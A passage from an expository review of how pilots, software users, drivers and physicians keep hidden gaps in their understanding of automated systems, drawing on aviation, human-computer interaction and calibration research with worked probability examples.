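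Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots learn with experience to choose a method to fit the altitude, the time available and the likelihood that the plan will change. They wrote that the new pilots "tended to always use the highest level of automation," but in their data the new pilots preferred the higher level, the keyboard unit, only when intercepting the radial. All six used the panel for the climb, and five used it for the descent. Over the three tasks, both groups chose the keyboard unit about a third of the time (6 times out of 18 for the new pilots and 15 out of 42 for the experienced pilots), but they used it on different tasks.

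Missing knowledge may explain the new pilots' choice in the descent. Five of the six could not describe how to program the descent, and five chose the panel, so at least four of those who chose the panel could not describe the programming. For them, level change was a workaround, whether or not they thought of it that way.

The radial doesn't fit this explanation. Five of the six new pilots chose lateral navigation, although all six had difficulty with it. A pilot has to suspect that a method will give him trouble before he starts to avoid it, and these pilots may not have had enough experience to suspect that.

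Seven of the fourteen experienced pilots also had difficulty with lateral navigation, but only one pilot chose it. So at least six pilots who had difficulty with lateral navigation avoided the problem by using the panel. At least six others could have used lateral navigation but also chose the panel, which was the better method at that altitude. An instructor watching them would have seen both groups make the same correct choice.

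These numbers are small, especially for the new pilots, and each pilot did each task only once. The experimenters told the pilots not to hurry so that they could follow what the pilots were doing. This removed much of the time pressure that is supposed to make pilots switch to the panel. The experiment is therefore evidence of what pilots prefer when they have time to think. The evidence that they switch to the panel under pressure comes from the survey and the training sessions.

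### The same habit in ordinary software

Users of office software also settle on a few methods, usually with less at stake. In *Patterns of experience in text editing*, Rosson (1983) asked whether experienced users inevitably develop the best strategies for their work. She raised the possibility that some frequent users settle at a lower level of skill than they could reach.

Her later work supports this. *Role of Experience in Editing* (1985) combined a survey of experienced users with automatic monitoring of their work, and both indicated that some users do not learn to exploit an editor's facilities simply by continuing to use it. The use of many time-saving techniques, such as assigning commands to function keys, was associated with the user's type of job and previous experience of other editors. However, Rosson's *Effects of Experience on Learning, Using, and Evaluating a Text Editor*,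 a survey of 121 secretaries, researchers and programmers at a research laboratory, found that experience with the same editor predicted several of the users' answers, including some about customisation.

Carroll and Rosson (1987) offered an explanation in *Paradox of the Active User*. People use a computer to produce something, such as a letter. Time spent reading the manual delays the letter, even if it would save more time later. People also interpret a new system through what they already know, so someone used to a typewriter may overlook how a word processor differs. The paradox is that wanting to get work done gives people a reason to learn the system but also keeps them from stopping to learn it.

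This would explain why people stop learning early, but not why they keep an inefficient method after thousands of repetitions. In *Resolving the Paradox of the Active User* (2004), Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray found that the inefficient methods people preferred tended to be well practised and usable for many different tasks. These methods also proceeded in small steps, each with an immediate result on the screen that suggested the next one. In one case, an expert architect using a computer drawing program followed the same order of steps he had long used with pencil and paper.

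On their account, people seldom choose a method once and for all. They choose one step at a time and usually take the easy one, even when the whole sequence takes more effort than a method that requires some planning first. The mode control panel is attractive for much the same reasons. Pilots can use it for most changes of heading, speed and altitude, and they soon see the aircraft respond.

Usage records confirm that people use only a small part of large programs. *Characterizing Large-Scale Use of a Direct Manipulation Application in the Wild* (Lafreniere, Bunt and colleagues, 2009) analysed two years of records from 211 users of an image editor. On average, a user applied 34 of its nearly 500 commands over the whole period, and about nine in any one session. The paper also summarised two older studies. In one, 168 users of the UNIX operating system each used an average of 50 commands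 over four months, out of 1,307 used by the whole group. In the other, 16 users of Microsoft Word used an average of 152 of its 642 commands.

People who use only a small share of a program's commands aren't necessarily missing anything, though. The median user of the image editor opened it only 11 times, and the median session contained six minutes of active work. Someone who wants to brighten a photograph doesn't need 500 commands. In the Word study, the number of commands a person used also depended heavily on how long the researchers had observed that person, so it is a poor measure of expertise. Rosson looked for useful techniques that experienced people had not learned, which is closer to the question here.

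### Giving up on a method after a failure

Operators may also drop a method they have tried. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed how this can leave a person with a lasting false impression of it. Someone who repeats methods that have worked and avoids those that have gone badly collects new evidence only about the methods they repeat. If a good method goes badly at the start, the person avoids it and never finds out how good it is. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

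An operator who overrates a method tends to correct the mistake, because they keep using the method and eventually see it fail. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the argument to people who use a method less often after a bad experience but don't give it up. They collect less evidence about the methods they think are poor, so they still tend to underrate them.

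If a mode works 9 times in 10 and users abandon it the first time it fails, they will use it an average of 1/0.1 = 10 times, counting the failure. But one in ten will give up after a single use, and just over half will have given up by the seventh. The success rates they have seen by the time they quit average only 74%, well below the true 90%. They won't correct that impression, because they never use the mode again.

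A cockpit mode that seems unreliable may be working as designed. For example, vertical navigation will not start a descent if the pilot has forgotten to set a lower altitude on the mode control panel. If he asks why it failed, he learns a rule that prevents the same failure next time. But if he just goes back to level change, he keeps the gap in his knowledge and gives up the method that would have exposed it again.

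Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias against good methods but makes people stay longer with bad ones. In the example, a user who gives up only after two failures in a row keeps the good mode for 110 uses on average instead of 10. But if the mode works only half the time, he keeps it for an average of six uses instead of two, and has three failures instead of one. The extra failures matter little in a word processor but could be serious on the approach to an airport.

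It is not clear how much of this happens among pilots. Denrell and March wrote about learning by people and organisations in general, and Sarter and Woods did not report how often pilots abandon a mode after a surprise. The closest finding in their survey is that some pilots lost confidence in the flight director's steering guidance when it seemed wrong or too abrupt. Pilots also can't always drop a mode they dislike, because their airline may expect them to use it.

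### The case for a small repertoire

A pilot could reasonably say he knows what he needs to know. If a method takes an hour to learn and saves five seconds each time, he has to use it 720 times to get the hour back, which would take 60 years at one use a month. He would also have to keep practising it, or he would forget it before he needed it.

The stronger reason for settling on a few methods is that it saves attention. During a descent, a pilot has to listen to controllers, look out for other traffic and prepare the aircraft for landing. Comparing five ways of losing altitude would leave him less attention for these tasks. A familiar method needs little thought, and because he knows what the aircraft normally does next, he is more likely to notice when it does something different. An unfamiliar method might therefore be a worse choice at 3,000 feet, even if it is more efficient in theory.

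Sticking to a few methods also makes it much easier for two pilots to check each other's inputs, as they are supposed to, because each knows what the other is likely to do. If a captain always starts a descent the same way, a first officer who has seen it many times will probably notice a missing step. This is also an argument for airline rules that restrict which modes pilots may use.

Relying on a few methods only works if both pilots use the same ones. Sarter and Woods warn that when pilots with different preferences fly together, and neither fully understands the other's methods, they may have trouble keeping track of what the aircraft is doing. People left to themselves may settle on different methods. Lafreniere and colleagues found that the vast majority of an image editor's commands had each been used by no more than 10% of users, though those users, unlike two airline pilots, had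 different jobs to do.

The pilots' preferences in the simulator are probably the best evidence in favour of a small repertoire. Most of the experienced pilots used the panel at low altitude and the keyboard unit when they were at high altitude and had time. Counting the methods they used would miss their skill in choosing between them. Two methods and a good rule for choosing will serve a pilot better than five methods and no rule.

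### When the familiar methods fail

These arguments hold for nearly every flight, but they depend on the pilot recognising the exceptions. A pilot who has never studied the rest of the system may not know what the exceptions are.

A pilot who avoids using part of the automation can still be affected by it. If he leaves vertical navigation to follow a controller's instruction, his earlier entries stay in the computer, and he will probably want to return to them later. Some surveyed pilots were unsure whether switching vertical navigation back on would return the aircraft to the planned path. In the simulator, pilots entered a new target but forgot to engage the mode that would use it 11 times. In four of those cases, the pilot had started with a mode on the panel and typed the new target into the keyboard unit, but forgot to switch to the programmed mode, so the aircraft kept following the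 panel. A pilot who had stayed in the programmed mode throughout would not have needed to switch.

A familiar method can also depend on a condition the pilot has never noticed because it has always been met. For example, the usual procedure for abandoning a takeoff is missing a step below 64 knots, as described earlier. A pilot who has practised it only at higher speeds has no reason to suspect that it is incomplete at lower ones.

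Woods and colleagues use the term "brittle tailoring" for ways of adapting to a machine that work well in ordinary conditions but fail in difficult ones. They class it as a latent failure, a weakness that can stay in a system for a long time without causing an accident.

Sometimes the automation disables a method that pilots rely on when time is short. Once the approach mode has captured both radio signals, selecting a heading or an altitude on the mode control panel no longer works, and the pilot has to find another method. The crew that was told to make room for other traffic discovered this.

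## Why does long experience leave the gaps in place?

Each flight gives a pilot another chance to encounter a situation that exposes a gap in their knowledge. Whether experience closes that gap within a career depends on how rare the situation is and on whether the pilot learns from it.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Let p be the chance that a particular situation arises on a given flight, q the chance that none of the pilot's familiar methods then deals with it, and r the chance that he then recognises the failure as a gap in his own knowledge. One flight exposes the gap with probability p × q × r, so the gap is still hidden after n flights with probability (1 − pqr)^n.

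Suppose, for illustration, that a situation arises on average once in 2,000 flights and that a pilot makes 400 flights a year. After five years, such pilots have each made 2,000 flights and have met the situation once on average. The chance that a pilot has never met it is (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000, or about 37%, while some pilots have met it several times.

Suppose also that a familiar method works half the time, and that the pilot recognises half of the failures as a gap in their own knowledge. The chance that a flight exposes the gap then falls to 1 in 8,000, and 78% of the pilots would still have the gap after five years. After 20 years, 37% would still have it.

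In this example, 37% of the pilots have never met the situation after five years. Another 41% have met it at least once but learned nothing from it, so their gap is still hidden. Workarounds and unrecognised failures therefore hide the gap from slightly more pilots than rarity alone does.

The same situation is not rare for the airline. If it employs 1,000 such pilots, together they meet the situation about 200 times a year, counting each pilot in a two-pilot crew separately. About 50 of those encounters expose the gap to the pilot. The table shows how the results change with how often the situation occurs, with q and r kept at one half.

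| Chance of the situation per flight | Pilots who have never met it after 2,000 flights | Pilots whose gap is still hidden after 2,000 flights | Encounters per year among 1,000 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | almost none | 8% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% | 78% | 200 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 98% | 20 |

The calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk, that flights are independent, and that q and r stay constant throughout a career. It also assumes that a pilot can discover the gap only by meeting the situation, and never forgets it afterwards. Pilots may also read about the situation, practise it in a simulator or hear about it from a colleague, so the formula may overstate how long gaps last.

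Other departures from the assumptions have the opposite effect. If half of the pilots fly routes where the situation never arises and the other half meet it once in 1,000 flights, the average is still once in 2,000 flights, but 57% of the pilots, instead of 37%, never meet it in 2,000 flights. Pilots may also get better at working around a weak spot, which lowers q, or forget what they once discovered.

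### What a quiet record can show

A pilot who has made 2,000 flights without being surprised by some part of the automation has some evidence that he understands it, but that evidence is probably weaker than it feels.

Suppose a pilot has flown 2,000 flights in five years without a surprise. If surprises came at a rate of x per flight, the chance of such a record would be (1 − x)^2,000, which falls to 5% when x is about 3 in 2,000. At 95% confidence, therefore, his record rules out only rates above about one surprise in 670 flights, or one every 20 months. To rule out a rate as low as 1 in 2,000, he would need about 6,000 flights without a surprise, which would take him 15 years.

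A clean record also leaves out the occasions when his usual method happened to work or he did not recognise the failure. If only a quarter of encounters lead to a recognised surprise, as in the example above, the situation itself could arise in 12 flights out of 2,000, or more than twice a year, without contradicting his record. Nor does the record show how serious the first surprise will be.

### What experience does correct

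Experience should do much more to close knowledge gaps about common situations than about rare ones, and the simulator experiment gives some support for this. Experienced pilots had a major advantage on three tasks, and one of these was programming an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, which is ordinary work for an airline pilot.

Another, predicting the effect of too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, is harder to classify. A careful pilot tries to prevent the loss of airspeed that triggers the protective switch to level change mode. But pilots in the survey reported this switch too often for it to be extremely rare, and a pilot has a good chance of noticing it because the rate of climb changes suddenly. So in the formula, p is moderate and r is fairly high.

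Experience gave no major advantage on the takeoff abandoned at 40 knots, a situation few pilots ever meet. The arithmetic would lead us to expect this pattern, but Sarter and Woods did not measure how often their pilots had met any of these situations.

### How daily use can shorten a rule

Javaux (1998) argued in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* that experience can create knowledge gaps as well as close them, a possibility the formula leaves out. Javaux, a work psychology researcher at the University of Liège, studied the 737's autopilot with the help of the Belgian airline Sabena.

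He took four modes that control the aircraft's vertical movement and wrote down every rule for when each mode becomes ready, engages or disengages. He found 44 rules. The operations manual was incomplete and in places wrong, and it scattered the rules for a single mode over several sections, so even a pilot who had studied it faithfully would have had gaps. To establish the rules, he also needed the maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and sessions in the simulator.

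Javaux estimated that the whole autopilot followed well over a hundred rules, perhaps more than two hundred. Pilots of later aircraft have more modes to learn. In *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains* (Javaux, 2005), he counted about 20 modes on the 737, 42 on the Airbus A340 and 44 on the A380.

A pilot who seldom uses a rule remembers it weakly and may forget it altogether. Javaux argued that pilots can also forget part of a rule they use all the time. In his account, a condition that is true almost every time a pilot applies the rule drops out of memory, leaving a shorter rule that is nearly always right. He called this process "frequential simplification".

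His best example is the button that makes the aircraft hold its present altitude, which works only if the aircraft has not captured the glideslope. Pilots use the button often, but almost never after capturing the glideslope. So they remember that pressing it holds the altitude and forget the condition. If a controller then tells them to level off during the final approach, they may press the button repeatedly without result. This would explain part of the trouble pilots had leaving the approach mode.

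If the condition were met 999 times out of 1,000, for example, remembering it would help a pilot only once in a thousand uses. The other 999 times, the button would work just as the shortened rule predicts, giving him more reason to trust that rule. Practice can therefore strengthen a mistaken belief about a control he uses every day.

Pilots also look for patterns, because they cannot easily remember a hundred separate rules. Javaux called this "inferential simplification". Many of the patterns are real. For example, pulling hard enough on the control column overrides any of the four modes he studied, so a pilot can learn one rule instead of four. But relying on a pattern causes problems when it has an exception.

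Both processes can produce the same mistake during a go-around. In an ordinary climb, a capture mode takes over and levels the aircraft off as it approaches the altitude the pilot has set. After a go-around flown with both autopilots engaged, it does so only if two further conditions hold. The set altitude must have been more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, must be set suitably for flight on one autopilot.

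Both conditions are usually true, so the few go-arounds a pilot makes give him little reason to remember them. He also knows that the aircraft levels off by itself in level change and vertical speed modes, and can easily assume that it always will. If either condition is false, the aircraft climbs through its assigned altitude, and a pilot who assumes it will level off may not be watching for this.

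### Did Javaux's predictions match the gaps?

Javaux first tried to predict difficulties from the complexity of each rule, measured as the average number of conditions a pilot has to check to know whether a mode will change. For instance, vertical speed mode engages by itself if altitude capture mode is active, the pilot selects a new altitude, and the new altitude differs from the old one by more than 100 feet. The pilot can stop checking as soon as one condition is false. If each condition is as likely to be true as false, he always checks the first condition, checks the second half the time, and checks the third a quarter of the time. That gives an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 checks, which is the score Javaux gave this rule.

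Three of the 44 rules had notably high scores, and all three concerned engaging another mode while the approach mode is active, where Sarter and Woods had found that pilots had much difficulty. But Javaux concluded that the measure could not explain or predict pilots' errors. He thought one reason was that each rule is scored in isolation, although pilots confuse rules that resemble one another. The score also gives equal weight to a condition that is almost always true and one that is true half the time, although his theory of forgetting depends on that difference.

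His account based on frequency and similarity did better. Together with the need to combine several rules and the design of the controls and displays, it explained most or all of the difficulties that instructors had reported or he had found in the literature. It also predicted several gaps that nobody had mentioned to him, which Sabena's instructors then confirmed.

The confirmed predictions are more impressive than the explanations, because it is easier to explain a difficulty you already know about. But Javaux did not report how many predictions he made or how many were wrong. He estimated the frequencies by interviewing instructors, some of whom rarely flew in airline service. Instructors at the same airline then confirmed the predictions. If the instructors he interviewed remembered a condition as rare because they had seen pilots get it wrong, the agreement would be partly circular.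 Javaux called his results preliminary and planned to test them with questionnaires and simulator experiments.

He also did not follow individual pilots over time, so he could not tell whether they had forgotten a condition or never learned it. If forgetting were the main cause, pilots fresh from training should know the rare conditions better than veterans. Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the two groups on the abandoned takeoff, which suggests that many pilots had never learned that rule.

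### Steps that pilots have to remember

A pilot can also know what he wants the automation to do but not remember how to make it do that. In *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001) reported an analysis of 102 tasks on the Boeing 777's flight management system. Feary worked at NASA, which supported the research.

Each task can be divided into five steps. The pilot translates the task into something the automation can do, finds the right page or panel, puts the data in the right format, enters it, and checks the result. At each step, labels and prompts may show him what to do. Without them, he has to rely on memory.

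About 74% of the tasks required pilots to memorise a sequence of actions. Pilots had to remember how to reach the right page in 35% of the tasks and the format of the data in 29%. Among infrequent tasks, defined as those arising less than once in 20 flights, 46% depended on memorised steps. Since the figure for all tasks was 74%, the share must have been even higher among frequent tasks, but pilots practise those regularly.

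One example is an instruction to fly parallel to the planned route, such as 20 miles to its right. For this, the pilot types "R20" on the route page. Nothing on the screen shows this format, and no other task uses it. Observers on airline flights saw pilots find it by trial and error.

Sherry and colleagues estimated that people complete a step less than half the time if they perform it rarely and have no visible cue. The estimate comes from general research on human-computer interaction, so it is at best a rough guide to what pilots would do. Their definition of "infrequent" includes even tasks that arise once in 20 flights, which is 20 times a year for a pilot who makes 400 flights annually. If memory for such tasks is unreliable, it is likely to be worse for something a pilot does once in five years.

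Pilots notice most of these memory failures at once, however, as with the rejected entries in the 737-300 survey, so the gaps do not stay hidden. Hidden gaps are a greater danger in the first and last of the five steps, where the pilot decides what to ask of the automation and judges whether it is doing what he intended. For example, the computer will accept a required speed and altitude at a point on the route, but its acceptance does not guarantee a descent path that meets both.

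### The first 18 months on a new aircraft

Sherry and colleagues also cited research indicating that pilots need 12 to 18 months of airline service to become skilled and efficient users of cockpit automation. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California San Diego, studied what pilots learn during roughly that period. He and Barbara Holder published early findings in 2001, and in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* (2007), Hutchins analysed how the pilots' understanding had changed.

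He interviewed fifteen pilots who were moving to the Airbus A320 from older aircraft types in their first days of training, after a few months of airline flying, after about a year, and after about 18 months. Researchers also watched from the cockpit's spare seat on flights connected with about half of the interviews.

The A320 has "selected" modes, in which the pilot sets the target, and "managed" modes, in which the computer works out targets from the programmed flight plan. The 737 has a similar division between its mode control panel and vertical navigation. Hutchins found that pilots mastered the selected modes before the managed ones. The pilots understood the automation through a few simple ideas, and most of their conceptual problems concerned managed descents, in which the computer calculates a path the aircraft can fly at the planned speeds with its engines at idle.

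Hutchins measured the change by counting how often the pilots used 22 terms related to the automation and analysing which terms they used in similar contexts. After a year, they talked more about selected modes than managed ones. After 18 months they still did, but they had begun to say more about managed modes. Their understanding of the managed descent was still incomplete.

*After 18 months in service*, a UC San Diego slide on the project, reports that by then the pilots knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect problems, but still lacked clear and complete models of how it behaved. Knowing when to expect problems lets pilots avoid them or watch more closely. But they learned this from problems they had already met, so it may not warn them about a situation they have never encountered.

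The evidence is limited because only seven of the fifteen pilots took part in the last interview, and those who stayed may have differed from those who dropped out. Counting words is also an indirect way to measure understanding, since a pilot may talk about a mode because he uses it often or because it confuses him. And 18 months is short compared with a career, so the study doesn't show what happens after ten years.

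### Do pilots with more hours understand more?

A larger study compared pilots at different stages of their careers. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which the automation had worked properly but surprised the crew. Each pilot received three of the five events. The researchers could use the answers of 178 pilots, whose experience ranged from 205 to 20,500 hours.

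In the easiest event, the aircraft flew through the radio signal that marks the line of the runway, because it had approached at too sharp an angle. About 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. For an autopilot that ignored a turn command just after takeoff, and for an aircraft that kept climbing after a late change of altitude, the figure was just under half. It fell to 29% when the aircraft failed to follow a change of runway, and to 21% when vertical navigation missed the altitudes it was supposed to meet during a descent. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but these appear to be numbers of pilots mistaken for percentages.)

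Neither rank, years of flying nor total hours predicted how well the pilots did. Pilots with more experience of automation gave slightly worse answers, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100, so a strong benefit from experience would probably have shown up.

The captains nevertheless rated the flight management system as more understandable than the first officers did. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, a survey of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, similarly found that pilots felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience. These feelings have some basis, since pilots in the study by Mauro and colleagues who considered the system more predictable explained more of the events. But thousands of uneventful hours can make a pilot more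 comfortable without much improving the pilot's ability to explain an unusual event.

The comparison between pilots of different ages is weakened because the captains learned to fly when training covered automation less. Experience may have taught them things that first officers now learn in training, which would make the groups look equal. The test was also demanding because pilots had to explain events on paper, including some that might not apply to their own aircraft. A pilot who cannot explain an event may still know how to handle it.

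The events that pilots found hardest do not seem to have been the rarest. Vertical navigation, which crews use routinely, was the largest source of confusion in the surveys described earlier. Mauro and colleagues suggest that pilots struggle when the explanation depends on how the computer stores and uses data they cannot see, as it does for the runway change and the missed altitudes. Overshooting the runway line is easier to understand because a pilot flying by hand can also do it if he approaches the line too sharply. In the formula, p may be fairly high for vertical navigation, but r is low. Rarity therefore explains some gaps well, such as the one about the abandoned takeoff, but not others.

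### Drivers learning adaptive cruise control

Driver assistance systems are much simpler than an airliner's automation, and studies can follow people from their first use of one. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle ahead. It has limits that drivers may not know about, such as objects it fails to detect.

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) examined how the first description a driver receives affects his later beliefs. They gave each of 51 drivers a realistic description that listed all the potential failures, an idealised one that left them out, or a wrong one. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation* reports that drivers who started with incorrect or incomplete mental models moved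 towards a realistic one with experience. Those who had to revise their beliefs the most came to trust the system less.

This is encouraging for limits that drivers meet, but less so for true warnings about limits they never meet. A driver who judges by experience alone can't tell such a warning from a false one, because he has never encountered the problem that either describes. He could discard both, just as Javaux thought pilots forget a condition that is nearly always satisfied.

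The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) followed new car owners during their first six months with adaptive cruise control, an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS). According to AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect*, the 39 drivers, aged 25 to 65, took six tests of their knowledge and confidence. Their understanding improved, and the Foundation attributed this largely to better knowledge of the system's limits, while their knowledge of how it works improved less.

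These drivers learned about limits from ordinary driving, but they knew less than a separate group who had received brief, thorough instruction. Repeated tests may also have taught them something by drawing their attention to limits they would not otherwise have considered.

Drivers can learn from rare situations if someone arranges for those situations to happen. In a later experiment, described in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *ADAS Mental Models Fact Sheet* (2023), researchers exposed drivers to different numbers and types of "edge cases", situations beyond what the system can handle, and examined the effects on drivers' understanding, trust, workload and use of the system. AAA's announcement, *When it Comes to Driving Assistance Technology, Familiarity Breeds Understanding* (2023), gives the general conclusion in its headline.

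Drivers' understanding of a system also affects how they react when it fails. *Mapping the Quality of Drivers' Mental Models to Safety and Performance* reports that drivers with a strong understanding of adaptive cruise control responded earlier in a simulator when the system failed to detect an object ahead. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared users and non-users of the system, 26 people in all. Among the users, mental models influenced reactions to a failure, but trust in the system did not.

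The six-month study has an advantage over the experiment with the 737-300 pilots because it measured knowledge and confidence in the same people. Some drivers knew a lot and were confident, some knew a lot but lacked confidence, and some had little of either. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023) notes that earlier research had also identified drivers who knew little but were highly confident. These drivers come closest to the operators Sarter and Woods described, and because they are confident, they see the least reason to read the manual.

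## Why do operators not notice what they do not know?

A wrong belief about a machine can last until something contradicts it. Operators get plenty of feedback about results but much less about whether their beliefs about the machine are correct. For example, a pilot who descends in level change mode sees the aircraft reach the right altitude whether or not he understands vertical navigation.

The remaining cause that Sarter and Woods proposed, poor feedback, affects an operator's confidence as well as his knowledge. A string of good results gives him reason to feel competent, and he is, at the tasks he does. If that feeling spreads to parts of the system he has never tested, he becomes more confident without knowing more, and his calibration gets worse.

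Woods and colleagues also write that an operator who seldom sees what a device is doing gets little practice at working out its state from the available indications. When a situation arises that could expose a gap in his knowledge, he may be unable to interpret those indications.

### How researchers score calibration

To score calibration, a researcher asks a person a set of questions and, after each answer, how likely it is to be correct. The simplest score is the person's average confidence minus the percentage they got right, so a positive score means overconfidence. Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 80% right scores zero.

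Suppose an operator answers 20 questions about an automated system, of which 16 concern routine situations and four concern rare ones.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 routine | 95% | 15 (94%) | 1 point |
| 4 rare | 85% | 1 (25%) | 60 points |
| All 20 | 93% | 16 (80%) | 13 points |

Nearly all of the overall score of 13 points, which might seem tolerable, comes from the four rare questions. If an examiner had asked only the routine ones, the operator would have looked almost perfectly calibrated.

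The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. If only one question in 100 concerned a rare situation, which might match the operator's ordinary work, his score would be about 2 points (0.99 × 1.25 + 0.01 × 60). The more closely a test resembles everyday work, the harder it is to detect this kind of overconfidence.

A more detailed method sorts the answers by stated confidence and checks, for example, whether answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. This would expose the problem here only because the operator was a little less sure of his answers about rare situations. If he had said 93% every time, all 20 answers would have fallen into one group, with the same 13-point error. The examiner therefore also has to sort the questions by how often the situations arise.

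Four questions are enough to suggest overconfidence but not to measure it. If the operator knew 85% of such answers, he would get one or none right only about 1% of the time. But if he knew 60%, he would do this badly about 18% of the time, and he would be overconfident by 25 points instead of 60.

### Experts who get regular feedback

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports some evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence. All of them get regular feedback on their judgements. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain soon finds out whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, he can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days he gave that figure.

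An operator seldom states what he expects the automation to do, let alone how sure he is, so he has no definite prediction to check. Feedback that is hard to use can also affect calibration, and Woods and colleagues cite Wagenaar and Keren's *Does The Expert Know?* (1986) for this. For example, a mode label means little to a busy pilot who doesn't know what the mode will do.

The good record of forecasters is only indirect evidence about operators, because forecasters and oddsmakers predict events, while an operator with a hidden gap misjudges his own knowledge. Wagenaar and Keren distinguished predictions, such as the chance of rain or of a patient dying in an operation, from confidence ratings, which are an expert's estimates of the chance that his own answers are correct, and argued that researchers had often confused them. Predicting events and judging one's own knowledge overlap when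 a pilot expects the aircraft to level off, but someone can be good at one and poor at the other.

Forecasters and operators also differ in ways other than the feedback they get, so comparing them can't show how much feedback alone contributes. Even a forecaster who is well calibrated about rain has few chances to check his judgement of a storm that comes once in a decade.

### Confusing use with understanding

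People also overrate how well they understand ordinary devices, as Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.

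Next, participants explained in writing how four of the items worked, step by step, and what caused each step. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. In several variations of this experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Researchers call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

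People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate when they judge their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts.

That difference matters because operators learn much of an automated system as a set of procedures. A pilot who feels sure he can make the aircraft descend is probably right, but he would be wrong to conclude from this that he also knows how the descent mode works.

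*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests how people might come to confuse understanding a device with being able to use it. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a person judging whether he understands a device may answer the easier question of whether he can use it. Pilots could easily do the same when they fill in a questionnaire about their understanding of the automation.

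Learners who already have a simple and apparently useful model may also resist learning a more complex one. Woods and colleagues describe research by Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson, who found that some medical students and even some practising physicians held oversimplified ideas about the body, such as treating closely connected processes as separate. A pilot who thinks of the mode control panel and vertical navigation as separate systems has a similar model, which works until the altitude set on the panel stops a programmed descent.

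Later researchers have reported the illusion in experts and children as well as in adult novices. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people can also expose it by explaining something unrelated. If someone lowers his rating of how well he understands one device after struggling to explain another, he can't have done so only because he found a specific gap in his knowledge of the first. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest about their knowledge in general without showing them where their gaps are.

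The basic experiment also compares people's opinions before and after the explanation, rather than comparing an opinion with a test score. Most people have little reason to study a zip, whereas pilots have trained on their equipment and have far more at stake.

Knowing only roughly how things work is often sensible. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people get by with sketchy explanations partly because they can rely on what others know. But *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know what they can easily get from an outside source, such as a search engine. An operator with a good manual might likewise believe he knows its contents until an emergency leaves him no time to open it.

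### New equipment in the operating room

Anaesthetists, like pilots, work with automated equipment under time pressure. In *Evaluating the human engineering of microprocessor-controlled operating room devices*, Cook, Potter and colleagues (1991) wrote that people widely recognised the design of such devices as a potential cause of incidents, but that few understood how to evaluate it.

Woods and colleagues cite that study as evidence that medical staff are often unaware of gaps and bugs in their mental models of a device, and that poor feedback is connected with this. Drawing on it and other research, they explain that users acquire mistaken beliefs by carrying over what they know from similar-looking equipment and by experimenting to fill in what the device doesn't show them. A poor display can hide an important event. It can also make two unrelated events appear connected, so even an attentive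 user learns something false.

Users may also judge from a device's simple appearance that there is little to learn about it, and so see no reason to look for gaps in their knowledge.

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed how physicians responded to a new patient-monitoring system in heart surgery. The system replaced separate instruments with one computer screen with windows and many menus. Physicians could arrange the data as they liked, but they had to remember where everything was and clear away windows that might cover something important. This extra work tended to fall at the busiest and most critical times.

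The physicians coped by keeping the screen in one fixed layout. They made changes only during quiet periods and followed set routines to avoid getting lost in the menus. These precautions were reasonable, but they probably limited what the physicians could learn about the system, as pilots' small repertoires do.

### The drug that kept flowing

One medical example comes from heart surgery, where Moll van Charante, Cook, Woods and their colleagues studied the use of an infusion controller, a device that regulates how fast a drug drips into a patient's vein. According to Woods and colleagues, the study began after a series of incidents in which patients received a drug while the device was supposed to be off or halted.

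A physician sets the controller's target rate in drops per minute. The device counts the drops as they form in a small chamber and adjusts the flow to match the target. If it cannot control the flow, it is supposed to stop and sound an alarm. It has three buttons, each with several functions, and a small screen that shows the target rate and messages. Physicians may set up as many as six of these devices for one operation.

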